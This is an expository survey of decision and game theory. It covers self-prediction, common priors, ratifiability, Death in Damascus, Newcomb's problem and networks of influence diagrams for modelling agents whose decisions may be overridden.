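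Aumann's appeal to an outside observer partly answers this objection, but his theorem also assumes that the players share the prior. If the prior belongs only to the observer, something else has to connect Ruth's beliefs with Carl's. One could require each player's local beliefs to match what the observer would believe after learning what that player knows. In the example, a cautious driver thinks the other is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and a bold driver is sure the other is cautious. Only one set of probabilities for the outcomes fits all these beliefs, and it gives 1/3 to each outcome except the crash. An observer could therefore work out the 2/3 from local beliefs, without Ruth having any credence about her present options. But Savage's theory doesn't require two people's local beliefs to fit together in this way.

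If there really is a mediator, Ruth can also use the 2/3 before she gets the message, to predict what she will choose afterwards. Levi and Spohn both allow such predictions. So correlated equilibrium supports Hájek less than it first seems to, because Ruth has already heard the message by the time she deliberates.

### The assumption of a common prior

Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He adds that probabilities are less personal than tastes, since people ask experts for them and criticise each other for wishful thinking.

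He also shows how little his theory predicts without it. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each has a safe act and two risky ones. If both take risks, the first player wins 9 when their acts match and loses 9 when they don't. Suppose the first player thinks they will match with probability 2/3, and the second thinks they will mismatch with probability 2/3. Each expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 by taking a risk, and only 2 by playing safe against an opponent who takes one. So both take risks and expect to profit, although their winnings must add up to zero.

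Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had earlier argued that rationality requires players to maximise expected utility given their beliefs about each other, but doesn't specify how they should form those beliefs. As Levi (1998) describes their view in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, and rational players needn't reach a Nash equilibrium or any other standard solution. Aumann replies that they overlook that a rational player must consider how others reason about her. His own example weakens this reply, since each player in it can know that the other is rational and still expect to win. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in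 Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, also denies that rationality necessarily leads to correlated equilibrium.

### Identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The assumption that players know their own acts causes trouble even when nobody disputes the prior. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, approaches it through an argument that identical, rational players should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. For Doug and Ed, the two colleagues competing for a prize, it goes as follows:

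1. Doug and Ed are identical and face the same problem, so they will choose alike.
2. Either both make a normal effort and get 2 each, or both make an extra effort and get 1 each.
3. Doug prefers 2 to 1, so he should make a normal effort, and so should Ed.

Dominance supports the opposite. Gilboa thinks the example points to a possible inconsistency in standard formulations of knowledge and decision, whether or not one accepts the argument. He recommends that formal definitions of choice and rationality not assume that an agent knows its own choice.

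If Doug and Ed must choose alike, a state-space model of their game has only two states, one where both make a normal effort and one where both make an extra effort. Doug knows his own act, so he knows which state he is in and what Ed does. Suppose both make a normal effort. To judge whether Doug is rational, we have to compare his payoff of 2 with what he would have got from extra effort. He would have got 3 if Ed's choice had stayed fixed, though the model has no state in which Doug makes an extra effort and Ed doesn't. He would have got 1 if Ed's choice had changed with his. The model doesn't determine which payoff to use, because it describes only what Doug does and not what would have happened otherwise.

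Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* examines how game theorists fill this gap. Aumann's definition of rationality fills it tacitly, by holding a player's beliefs about the others fixed while she considers different acts. Hyun Song Shin later made this an explicit axiom. Under this axiom, Doug compares 2 with 3 and should have made an extra effort. If he may instead believe that Ed would have matched his extra effort, he compares 2 with 1, and his normal effort is rational.

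Another proposal, by Eduardo Zambrano, is to judge an act by the beliefs the player would have had if she had chosen differently. Bonanno shows that this gives odd results in a game much like chicken. Suppose Ruth is bold, knows that Carl is bold too, and gets a payoff of 0. If she had been cautious, she would have believed that Carl was cautious, and boldness is the best reply to caution. By Zambrano's standard, Ruth's boldness is therefore rational, even though she expects it to lead to a crash.

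Whichever way one fills the gap, Bonanno judges a player's rationality by what she believes would happen, even if she is wrong. Someone who wants hot water and turns the tap marked "hot" acts rationally even if a plumber has swapped the labels. Similarly, Doug would get more from normal effort if his opponent were a computer that copies his choice. But extra effort would still be rational if he believed that his opponent's choice didn't depend on his.

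Bonanno argues that Doug can expect Ed's choice to match his own without believing that he influences it. He is replying to critics of the identical-players argument, who say that Doug can't influence Ed because they choose at the same time. He borrows an example from Aumann, in which a third player expects two others to act alike because they may have gone to the same business school, although she doesn't know what it teaches. Their shared training is a common cause of both choices. If she can reasonably believe this about two other people, Bonanno sees no reason why Doug can't believe it about himself and Ed. He concludes that such beliefs may be far-fetched but "are not necessarily irrational".

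The comparison supports Doug's expectation that he and Ed will choose alike, but it doesn't fully support his treating his own choice as evidence about Ed's training. The third player is predicting both of the choices she thinks are connected, while Doug is making one of them. Ramsey and Joyce denied that a deliberating agent should use its choice as evidence in this way, so the business school example raises the dispute over Newcomb's problem again.

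### Beliefs before the choice

Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, follows Gilboa's advice and models what a player believes just before she chooses, in games where everyone sees all earlier moves. A state specifies only how the game is actually played. Whenever play reaches a player's turn, she considers a set of states possible, and for each available act the set must include at least one state in which she takes it. So she rules out no option and has a belief about what would follow each one.

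The models assign no probabilities to acts, so they satisfy both Levi's weak thesis and his strong one. A player acts irrationally only if the worst result she thinks another act could have is better than the best result she thinks her own act could have.

Suppose again that Doug chooses first and expects Ed to make an extra effort whatever Doug does. Doug can hold this belief both in a state where he then makes an extra effort and in a state where he makes a normal effort. He is rational in the first state and irrational in the second. In Aumann's model, his beliefs in the two states would have to differ, at least about his own act.

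The same definitions can be applied to the original game, in which Doug and Ed choose simultaneously. The verdict then depends on what Doug believes about Ed:

| Doug's belief about Ed | Result of normal effort | Result of extra effort | Rational choice for Doug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal effort, whatever Doug does | 2 | 3 | Extra |
| Extra effort, whatever Doug does | 0 | 1 | Extra |
| The same as Doug | 2 | 1 | Normal |
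| Either, whatever Doug does | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | Either |

The last row is surprising because extra effort dominates normal effort. Extra effort gives Doug 3 instead of 2 if Ed makes a normal effort, and 1 instead of 0 if Ed makes an extra effort. But under Bonanno's definition, Doug believes extra effort is better only if every possible result of it is better than every possible result of normal effort. Doug doesn't believe this, because mutual extra effort gives him 1 and mutual normal effort gives him 2.

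Assigning probabilities to Ed's choice would restore the usual conclusion that Doug should make an extra effort. If Doug's credence that Ed will make a normal effort is p whichever act Doug considers, normal effort has an expected payoff of 2p and extra effort has one of 1 + 2p. Doug still needs no credence about his own act, but he must believe that Ed's choice is independent of his, which the identical-players argument denies. Modelling Doug's beliefs before he chooses therefore removes the puzzle about what would have happened if he had done something he knows he isn't doing, but it doesn't settle whether he should cooperate with someone just like him.

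### Backward induction without hypothetical strategies

Suppose that no player moves more than once in a game with several moves. Suppose also that everyone whose turn actually comes is rational, is certain what would follow each of her possible acts, and has no false belief about how the game will go. Bonanno proves that the outcome is then one that a Nash equilibrium could produce.

Rational play may not lead to the outcome of backward induction. Suppose Ruth moves first in a version of chicken. She believes that Carl will be bold whatever she does, so she expects 2 from caution and 0 from boldness. She is cautious, and Carl is bold because 7 is better than 6. Both have acted rationally, and Ruth was right about what Carl would do. But if she had been bold, Carl would have had to choose between 2 for caution and 0 for boldness. By backward induction, she should have expected him to be cautious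 in that case, and been bold herself to get 7.

The second result depends on an assumption that rules out beliefs like Ruth's. The first player must believe that, whatever she does, the next player will be rational, certain and correct, and will believe the same about the players who follow. The outcome is then always one that backward induction selects, even if some players move more than once.

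Earlier models usually gave each player a complete strategy, including moves at positions that the game never reaches. This raises the question of what to believe about a player who could only have reached a position by moving irrationally. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that someone who is sure a player is rational doesn't have to stay sure after seeing that player make an irrational move. Bonanno avoids the question by describing beliefs only at positions that play reaches. As a result, his model can't be used to determine whether Ruth's belief about what Carl would have done was true.

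In a later version of his paper, which Bonanno quotes, Gilboa agrees with Levi and Spohn that a player can have beliefs about her own later moves. He treats a later decision as made by a different "agent" of the same person. Bonanno describes a game in which a player could raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by changing both of her moves. She rationally settles for 1 because she takes it as given that she would make the wrong second move.

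Bob, the baseball manager, is in a similar position on the first pitch. He doubts that he will choose rationally on the second, so he doesn't meet Bonanno's condition for backward induction. If the pressure could also take over his present choice, neither Aumann's model nor Bonanno's would describe him without changes, because both represent the act a player takes but don't separately represent a decision that she fails to carry out.

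Aumann considers a related case, in which a player commits to a random device before she knows what it will pick. He suggests counting the commitment as one of her acts. By analogy, Bob's options would be to decide for or against pitching out, and deciding against it would still lead to a pitch out with probability 0.3. Aumann shows that adding random commitments to a game leaves its correlated equilibria unchanged, because the players keep all their original acts. That result doesn't extend to Bob, because he can no longer make sure that he doesn't pitch out.

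## Choices whose value depends on their being expected

In the game of chicken, the prior probability that Ruth would be cautious had no effect on which act was best for her. That probability can matter a great deal when her payoff depends on whether somebody foresaw her act. A prediction of her act then changes the values of her options, and if the new values make a different act best, the prediction has to change too. Some philosophers want to exclude such predictions from the agent's reasoning. Others allow them and look for a fixed point, where the prediction no longer has to change.

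### A bonus for choosing irrationally

Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) starts with a puzzle that involves no predictor. Mr Z shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each, and Adam may take either the left box or both. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises a $100 bonus if Adam chooses irrationally, meaning that Adam takes one option while believing the other would be better.

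Taking one box looks irrational because it gives up $10. But if Adam takes one box to get the bonus, he expects to end up with $110. He then believes he is doing the best he can, so his choice is rational and he gets only $10, without the bonus. If he instead takes both boxes to get the bonus, that choice is rational for the same reason, and he again misses the bonus.

Gaifman compares this to the liar paradox. The sentence "This sentence is not true" is true if it isn't, and isn't if it is. Calling it neither true nor false doesn't help, because then it isn't true, which is what it seems to say. Adam runs into the same difficulty if he gives up on the bonus and takes both boxes for the $20. Taking both is then the only rational choice, so taking one box would be irrational and would apparently have earned the bonus. Gaifman resolves both problems by denying that the liar sentence says anything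 that could be true and that Mr Z's offer describes anything Adam can aim for. Adam should therefore ignore the offer and take both boxes.

Nobody can ever give the liar sentence a truth value, but anyone can check whether Adam has earned the bonus once he has chosen. The offer is useless to him only while he is deliberating. If he took one box on a whim, believing that two would be better, he would receive $110.

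In a companion puzzle called the Rational Man, Mr Z pays the $100 bonus for a *rational* choice. Adam takes both boxes and gets $120. The difficulty arises if the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. If paying him is the rational choice, Adam gets 20 − 11 + 100 = $109 by paying and only $10 by not paying. If not paying is the rational choice, he gets $110 by not paying and $9 by paying. Each assessment supports itself, much as "This sentence is true" can be called true or false without contradiction. Gaifman again leaves out the bonus, so Adam compares $9 with $10 and does not pay the locksmith.

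### Cassandra's paradox

Gaifman's more realistic example concerns expert advice. Clive asks his friend Eve for a loan of $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, a shrewd judge of people, warns Eve against making the loan.

| Outcome of lending | Eve's utility | Eve's credence | Cassandra's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
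| Clive never repays | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Not lending has a utility of 0, while lending has an expected utility of 8.9 by Eve's own credences. Because Cassandra has a good record, Eve gives Cassandra's credences a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2. This lowers the expected utility of lending to −0.86, so Eve should refuse.

Then Eve hears that Cassandra has also predicted that she will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, this prediction fails and Cassandra's record gets worse. If Cassandra's weight drops to 0.7 as a result, lending has an expected utility of 0.36, so Eve should have lent the money. If she lends it, Cassandra's record improves, and Eve should give the warning even more weight than before.

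The paradox doesn't depend on precise calculations. Suppose Eve takes the advice of anyone whose predictions have been right at least 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise does what she wants, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right in seven predictions out of eight. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record becomes eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, so Eve should have taken her advice and refused. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so she should have lent.

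In Gaifman's view, Eve can't base a choice on Cassandra's reliability and also use that choice to judge whether Cassandra is reliable. She may use the result in later decisions, but not in this one. She should disregard the prediction about herself and refuse the loan. The same goes for an adviser who adds, "And I know you'll take my advice." Taking the advice would improve his record, but that is no extra reason to take it.

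### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman's general rule is that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act and its results, but not to the agent's *choosing* it. He makes an exception for signals to other people. For example, a woman may meet a friend at the airport, even though he needs no help, so that he will know she chose to come.

He defends the principle as a cure for paradoxes, but his main argument is that people can bring about acts but not their own reasons. If Mr Z offers Adam $100 to raise his arm, Adam can raise it for the money. If Mr Z offers $100 for *choosing* to raise it, Adam can raise it and try to look as if he means it. But even if Mr Z had a device that detected intentions, Adam couldn't acquire an intention by trying to have it.

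The principle keeps an agent's estimate of how likely she is to choose an act out of her deliberation, because the estimate refers to the choosing. Gaifman thus reaches Levi's and Spohn's conclusions by a different argument. These estimates could also enter deliberation indirectly. If Eve had a credence about some event and thought her choice was correlated with it, she could infer something about how likely she was to choose each option. Gaifman therefore requires that, if she believes her choice X has no bearing on an event Y, her credences satisfy P(Y given X) = P(Y). He allows probabilities for the choices as long as they don't affect the decision.

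People do sometimes say they are 70 per cent likely to accept a job. Gaifman suggests that such a person has handed the decision to a "partner" who acts on feeling or inclination and whose habits she knows from experience. This fits Bob, the baseball manager, fairly well, since his 0.3 is a probability that he will give in to pressure and doesn't describe his deliberation.

The principle works best when the excluded prediction has nothing to do with the stakes, as when Cassandra's being right about Eve doesn't affect whether Clive will repay. But in Newcomb's problem the prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the principle doesn't settle whether the agent's choice has a "bearing" on the contents. If it has none, the argument for taking one box is circular. Gaifman says it does, and he would take one box. He argues that an agent who has watched one-boxers get rich in trial after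 trial can't seriously maintain that her choice makes no difference to what she will find, even if she can't understand how. But this counts a correlation with no known causal influence as a bearing, which the principle seemed designed to prevent.

Gaifman is stricter about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Doug argues that he and Ed will choose alike because they reason alike. Gaifman rejects this argument as cyclic because it refers to Doug's own choosing. The argument also undermines itself, because if Ed accepts it and makes a normal effort, Doug does better by making an extra effort.

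### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey's approach was to let the agent take its own decision into account. He called a decision ratifiable if the act would still be the best one by the beliefs the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the credences the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

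U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has decided to take one box thinks the opaque box is almost certainly full. One box is then worth $990,000 to her and both are worth $991,000, so she would rather take both. If she has decided to take both, she thinks the opaque box is almost certainly empty and still prefers both, which are worth $11,000 to her, over one, which is worth $10,000.

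Jeffrey hoped that ratifiability would let evidential decision theory give the same answers as causal decision theory without relying on causal concepts. Skyrms points out that the agent still needs causal judgement to identify which states lie outside her influence. He also finds ratifiability in Aumann's theory of correlated equilibrium. When the mediator tells Ruth to be cautious, caution is her best act given that she is going to be cautious, so it is ratifiable.

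### Death in Damascus

Some decisions have no ratifiable option. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the best-known example in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces it to a tale from the ninth century or earlier. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already lists one of the two cities, based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be, and the man will die only if he is in that city.

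Suppose the prediction is right with probability 0.9 whichever city he chooses, survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the ride costs 0.2. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The causal expected utilities are:

- Aleppo: 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.8p
- Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8p

If he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −0.1 and Damascus 0.9. If he is sure that he will stay, Damascus is worth 0.1 and Aleppo 0.7. In both cases, the city he expects to choose is worth less than the other. The two cities are worth the same, 0.4, only when p, his probability of going to Aleppo, is 0.375.

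Evidential expected utility has no such instability, because it treats each act as evidence of where Death is. The man has a 0.1 chance of surviving in either city, so Aleppo is worth −0.1 and Damascus 0.1, and he should stay in Damascus whatever he predicts he will do. For a causal decision theorist, the value of each city depends on p.

Skyrms's model of deliberation shows how the man might reach 0.375. As he becomes more confident of the better city, his credence about where Death is changes too, and he has to value both cities again. Suppose that in each round he changes p by a quarter of the difference between the two values:

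| Round | p | Aleppo | Damascus | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 | −0.050 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.340 | 0.460 | −0.030 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.436 | −0.018 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.378 | 0.422 | −0.011 |

His credence approaches 0.375. If he reacted five times as strongly, it would alternate between 0.5 and 0.25 forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, though it will settle if the reactions weaken over time. In this problem, continuous deliberation always converges.

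Skyrms also shows that too much self-knowledge can lead an agent in this kind of problem into contradiction. Suppose the man is certain that he will choose whichever city is best according to his final credences, and he knows how he would break a tie. He can then work out which city he will choose, so p must be 0 or 1. But the other city would then be better, which contradicts his certainty that he will choose the best one. If he doesn't know how he would break a tie, the only value of p consistent with the rest of his self-knowledge is 0.375. If he will in fact choose the best city but isn't certain of it, p could have any value.

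### Predictions that make themselves right

Other decisions have more than one ratifiable option. In one of Skyrms's examples, a "nice demon" rewards an agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. The agent is certain that the demon predicted correctly, so if her credence that she will do act 1 is p, act 1 is worth p and act 2 is worth 2(1 − p). If she starts with p = 0.9, act 1 is worth 0.9 and act 2 only 0.2, so deliberation makes her more confident that she will do act 1, and she ends up with 1. If she had started with p below two thirds, she would have ended up with 2. A prediction can therefore be a fixed point even when another would leave the agent better off.

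The feedback can arise even if nobody predicts the choice. In Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, a reliable oracle tells a pauper that he will survive an upcoming battle. He can spend his life's savings on armour, which raises the chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent, and he values his life ten times as much as his savings. If he expects to go without armour, he infers that he will survive without it, so buying it would be a waste. If he expects to buy it, he infers that it will probably save him. With credence c that he will buy it, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c, so he should buy the armour if c is above 0.2.

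Gallow thinks causal decision theory is at fault because its advice can depend on what the agent predicts they will do. In his view, doing something shouldn't change whether it is permitted. But he defends the values on which the theory bases its advice. He thinks that if the man finds himself riding to Aleppo, he should believe he would be better off in Damascus.

### What to do at the fixed point

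At p = 0.375 the options of the man in Damascus are tied, but he still has to choose where to be tomorrow, and Armendt advises him to "just pick". *Dynamic Deliberation*, a discussion of Skyrms's model, suggests treating such a figure, which isn't an instruction, as the best estimate of what the agent would do if forced to choose in that state.

Picking doesn't end the instability. Once the man is on the road to Aleppo, p is close to 1 and he wishes that he had stayed. Frank Arntzenius counts regret that one can foresee against the rationality of an act, while James Joyce and Armendt do not. They also disagree about whether the man has to reach the fixed point before he acts:

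- Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the fixed point.
- Joyce holds that an agent must use all free information before deciding, and deliberation keeps supplying free information until it reaches the fixed point.
- Armendt requires only that the agent do what is best by its credences when it acts. If the man has to decide while p is 0.5, he should stay. Thinking takes time, and it can be rational to stop early.

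Armendt uses this view to answer an objection by Andy Egan. If Mary shoots at her rival, she gains 10 if she hits him and loses 10 if she misses. If she doesn't shoot, she gets 0. She believes she is a good shot, but also that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. While she expects not to shoot, she thinks she would hit, so shooting has the higher causal expected utility. Egan finds shooting clearly irrational. Armendt replies that this calculation uses credences Mary gives up as soon as she leans towards shooting. She then thinks she has the lesion and would miss, so refraining looks better. But when she leans towards refraining, shooting looks better again. Egan's intuition relies on stopping after the first shift, which Armendt sees no reason to do.

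*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) raises a more basic objection to the fixed point. At p = 0.375, the man values each city at 0.4, yet he believes that he has only a 10 per cent chance of survival. His actual expected value, including the possible cost of the ride, is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.025. In the paper's own version, the man is sure that Death will be wherever he goes, the ride costs very little, and the fixed point is a 49.95 per cent probability of Aleppo. He may then pay for the ride although he never believes that he can escape. According to the paper, this happens because he believes that Death's location is correlated with his own but calculates as if the two were independent.

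Gallow would reply that the man is wrong to think he can't avoid Death just because he can't avoid expecting to meet him wherever he goes. He can still choose the other city. If a friend could see Death waiting in Aleppo, the friend would beg him to stay in Damascus, and staying would save his life. This is a good defence of the claim that his act makes a difference, but it doesn't help him decide where to go, because he doesn't know what the friend can see.

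According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing *degrees* of ratifiability. An option's degree is its value minus that of the alternative, both calculated assuming the agent takes that option. For Aleppo this is −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0, and for Damascus it is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The man should therefore stay in Damascus, whatever he predicts. Jack Spencer objects that in some cases the rule forbids the option the agent is going to take, even though taking it shows the agent that it has the best prospects.

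### Whether the man can toss a coin

Harper's solution is to randomise. If the ride costs nothing and Death can't predict how a fair coin will land, tossing the coin is ratifiable and gives the man an even chance of survival.

If Death is equally likely to be in either city when the man decides to toss a coin, staying is worth 0.5 and going to Aleppo is worth 0.3 because of the cost of the ride, so he would rather stay than toss. Suppose instead that Death knows the odds the man uses, though not the outcome, and goes to Aleppo with the same probability as he does. If that probability is 0.4, both cities are worth 0.4 to the man, so the mixed act is ratifiable.

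This time he really can expect 0.4, compared with 0.025 when he was undecided. His credence of 0.375 at the fixed point was only uncertainty about a choice that Death could predict with 90 per cent accuracy. To escape, he needs a device whose output Death can't predict. Arntzenius proposes that acting with a credence of x in one option is itself a mixed act, but that helps the man only if Death can't foresee how his indecision will end.

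Many versions of these problems rule out randomising. Death may find anyone who tosses a coin, and in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds this as odd as penalising people for using logarithms. Armendt warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. Skyrms notes that randomising could reduce the agent's payoff, or that the predictor might foresee the result.

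Neal shows that randomising can also change what a choice is evidence of. Suppose half the participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and predicts each group's more likely choice is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer, before her randomising device picks an option, that the predictor expects her to take one box and that the opaque box is therefore full. The device's pick gives her no further evidence about what the box contains.

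### What the chooser knows about the prediction

Neal argues more generally that Newcomb's problem brings evidential and causal decision theory into conflict only if nothing the participant knows changes her credence that the prediction is right, given either choice. Whether this condition holds depends on what she knows about how the predictor works.

He takes an example from a paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger. A philosophy student faces the boxes after an oracle has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that almost all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Taking only that box would give her no reason to think otherwise.

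Neal also describes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts people into groups by a trait they don't know they have, such as a gene variant. In one of his numerical examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor forecasts one box for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. It correctly predicts the choices of about 77 per cent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

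| What the participant knows | Credence that the opaque box is full if she takes one box | The same if she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Not her group | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| She is in the larger group | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| She is in the smaller group | 1 | 1 |

If a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know her group, taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 770,000 and taking both has one of 231,000. If she does know it, taking both is worth 1,000 more than taking one, whichever group she is in, so she should take both under evidential as well as causal decision theory. Neal argues that she should take both even if she doesn't know her group.

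Neal's example is a problem for Gaifman's case for one-boxing, which relied on the choice somehow having to affect what is in the box. The example describes the whole mechanism, and the choice does not affect the contents. The participant only learns something about her group from her choice.

Neal thinks that nearly perfect predictions in Newcomb's problem would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory favours taking only that box.

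Knowing more would also help the man in Damascus. Suppose he learns that Death's book is based only on a person's trade, and that it names Damascus for 90 per cent of merchants like him. His leaning towards one city is then no longer evidence of where Death is. Aleppo is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and staying is worth 0.1, so he should ride to Aleppo, and being sure that he will go doesn't change either value.

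Ellery Eells argued that self-knowledge could have a similar effect in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction and the choice both result from the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. She should then take both boxes, even if she maximizes evidential expected utility. Paul Horwich objected that she may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Simon Huttegger has since developed Eells's argument using Skyrms's model of deliberation, but accepts that it can fail if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she makes decisions.

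## Assigning probability to another procedure making one's decision

Gal and Pfeffer developed networks of influence diagrams, a graphical language in which an agent can assign probabilities to the procedures by which other people make their decisions and to those by which it will make its own. They designed it to describe beliefs like those of Bob, the baseball manager, who thinks that on the second pitch he may give in to pressure and pitch out, regardless of what he then judges best. The man in Damascus doesn't have this kind of doubt, because he is unsure where Death will be but certain that he will go to the city he chooses.

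### Blocks and Mod nodes

An influence diagram shows a decision problem, with ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into an oval or a diamond means that the arrow's source affects the event's probability or the utility's value. An arrow into a rectangle means that the agent knows the source when it decides. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended these diagrams to several agents. In the diagram of a single pitch, arrows run from the score to both managers' decisions, because both know who is leading. No arrow connects the two decisions, because Alice and Bob choose at the same time.

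Each node in a network of influence diagrams is itself an influence diagram, which Gal and Pfeffer call a block. A block describes one way of seeing the situation and making decisions in it. Inside a block, a "Mod node" holds one agent's probabilities for which block the decision-maker uses to make a particular decision. Every agent that makes a decision in a block has a Mod node for every decision in that block, including its own.

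The simplest version of the baseball example has one pitch and three blocks. In the main block, both managers deliberate. In another, Alice follows the experts, who want her to order a steal, and in the third, Bob follows them by pitching out. Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision gives 0.7 to her following the experts and 0.3 to her deliberating, and Alice has matching beliefs about Bob. Each manager's Mod node for his or her own decision gives probability 1 to the main block, so both are certain that they will deliberate themselves. When Gal and Pfeffer add a second pitch, Bob is no longer certain of this. His Mod node for his own second decision gives 0.7 to the main block and 0.3, his override probability q, to a block in which he pitches out whatever the score.

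The other procedure can be either a reflex or a deliberation. If the other block has an oval in place of the decision, the agent acts there like an automaton with fixed probabilities. If it has a rectangle, the agent deliberates there too, perhaps from different beliefs, so an override can be a careful calculation based on a mistaken view of the world.

A Mod node affects what the agent does, but the agent can't see its value when deciding. So Bob can't adopt the strategy "hold back if I am thinking clearly, and pitch out if the pressure has got to me". He can only choose an action on the assumption that his deliberation determines what he does.

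### One diagram with a switch

To solve a network, Gal and Pfeffer convert it into a single influence diagram. Bob's second decision becomes four connected nodes:

1. a rectangle for what Bob decides when he deliberates;
2. the Mod node, which picks deliberation with probability 0.7 and pressure with probability 0.3;
3. an oval for what he does under pressure, which is always to pitch out;
4. an oval for what he actually does.

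The last oval is a multiplexer, a switch that copies one of its inputs. Bob's act is the decision in the rectangle if the Mod node is set to deliberation, and the pressured act if it is set to pressure. Later events, such as whether Bob's team catches the runner, depend on the act and not on the decision. The combined diagram has a separate copy of these events for each agent, because agents who disagree about how Bob decides will also disagree about what is likely to follow.

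Once the blocks form one diagram, existing methods can find its Nash equilibrium. This gives two strategies for each decision. The best response strategy consists of the probabilities in the rectangle, and the actually played strategy consists of the probabilities in the last oval. For any act a,

played(a) = (1 − q) × best response(a) + q × other procedure(a)

The two strategies depend on each other, because each agent's best response has to take account of what everyone will actually do, which includes the best responses. The value of q stays fixed here, whereas game theorists usually shrink trembles towards zero.

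Gal and Pfeffer explain in *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* why they want both strategies. Game theorists usually derive what rational players should do and treat the result as a prediction. This doesn't work for real agents, who may be partly irrational or may decide using a model that differs from the real world.

The diagram conflicts less than it may seem to with Spohn's and Levi's ban on self-prediction. A rectangle has no probabilities until somebody solves the diagram, so Bob starts with a credence about which procedure will determine his decision but none about what he will conclude if he deliberates. Before solving the diagram, he can say only that the probability of pitching out is between 0.3 and 1. Solving it gives him a single probability, but he reaches that by deliberating, and Liu and Price allow credences formed this way.

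### Which loops are allowed

A network may contain loops. Suppose Bob believes that the runner is slow and that Alice believes the runner is fast. In the block that Bob thinks Alice is using, Alice thinks that Bob is using the main block. Each block then refers to the other, which represents an endless chain of "I believe that you believe that I believe".

Gal and Pfeffer forbid a loop only if the same agent models itself making the same decision at every step. Suppose Bob has two blocks for his second pitch, and each has a probability of one half of passing the decision to the other. With probability one quarter, both pass it on. Bob then does in each block whatever he does in the other, so nothing determines what he does. Either pitching out or not pitching out would be consistent. Gaifman's Rational Man faced the same problem, since either assessment of his choice supported itself.

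The loop between Alice and Bob doesn't have this defect, because each of them has a real choice to make. Predicting the other's act affects which strategy is best for each player, but doesn't directly fix what that player does. Their strategies depend on each other as in matching pennies, and the equilibrium calculation handles that kind of dependence. When an agent models itself, by contrast, the switch copies the act itself from one block to another. Gal and Pfeffer prove that the combined diagram has no circular arrows as long as the network has no loops of pure self-modelling.

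### When an override changes the best choice

Suppose Bob has one decision to make, nobody else responds to it, and some other procedure takes over with probability q and does b. If he decides on a, he can expect

(1 − q) × u(a) + q × u(b)

Only the first part depends on his decision. As long as q is below 1, the best act to decide on is the one that would be best without the override. Suppose not pitching out is worth 10 and pitching out is worth 8. If q is 0.3, deciding against pitching out is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and deciding in favour is worth 8. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4, so careful thought is worth a little less to him, but expecting to fail gives him no reason to decide on a worse act. At q = 1 all his decisions are worth the same, because none of them has any effect.

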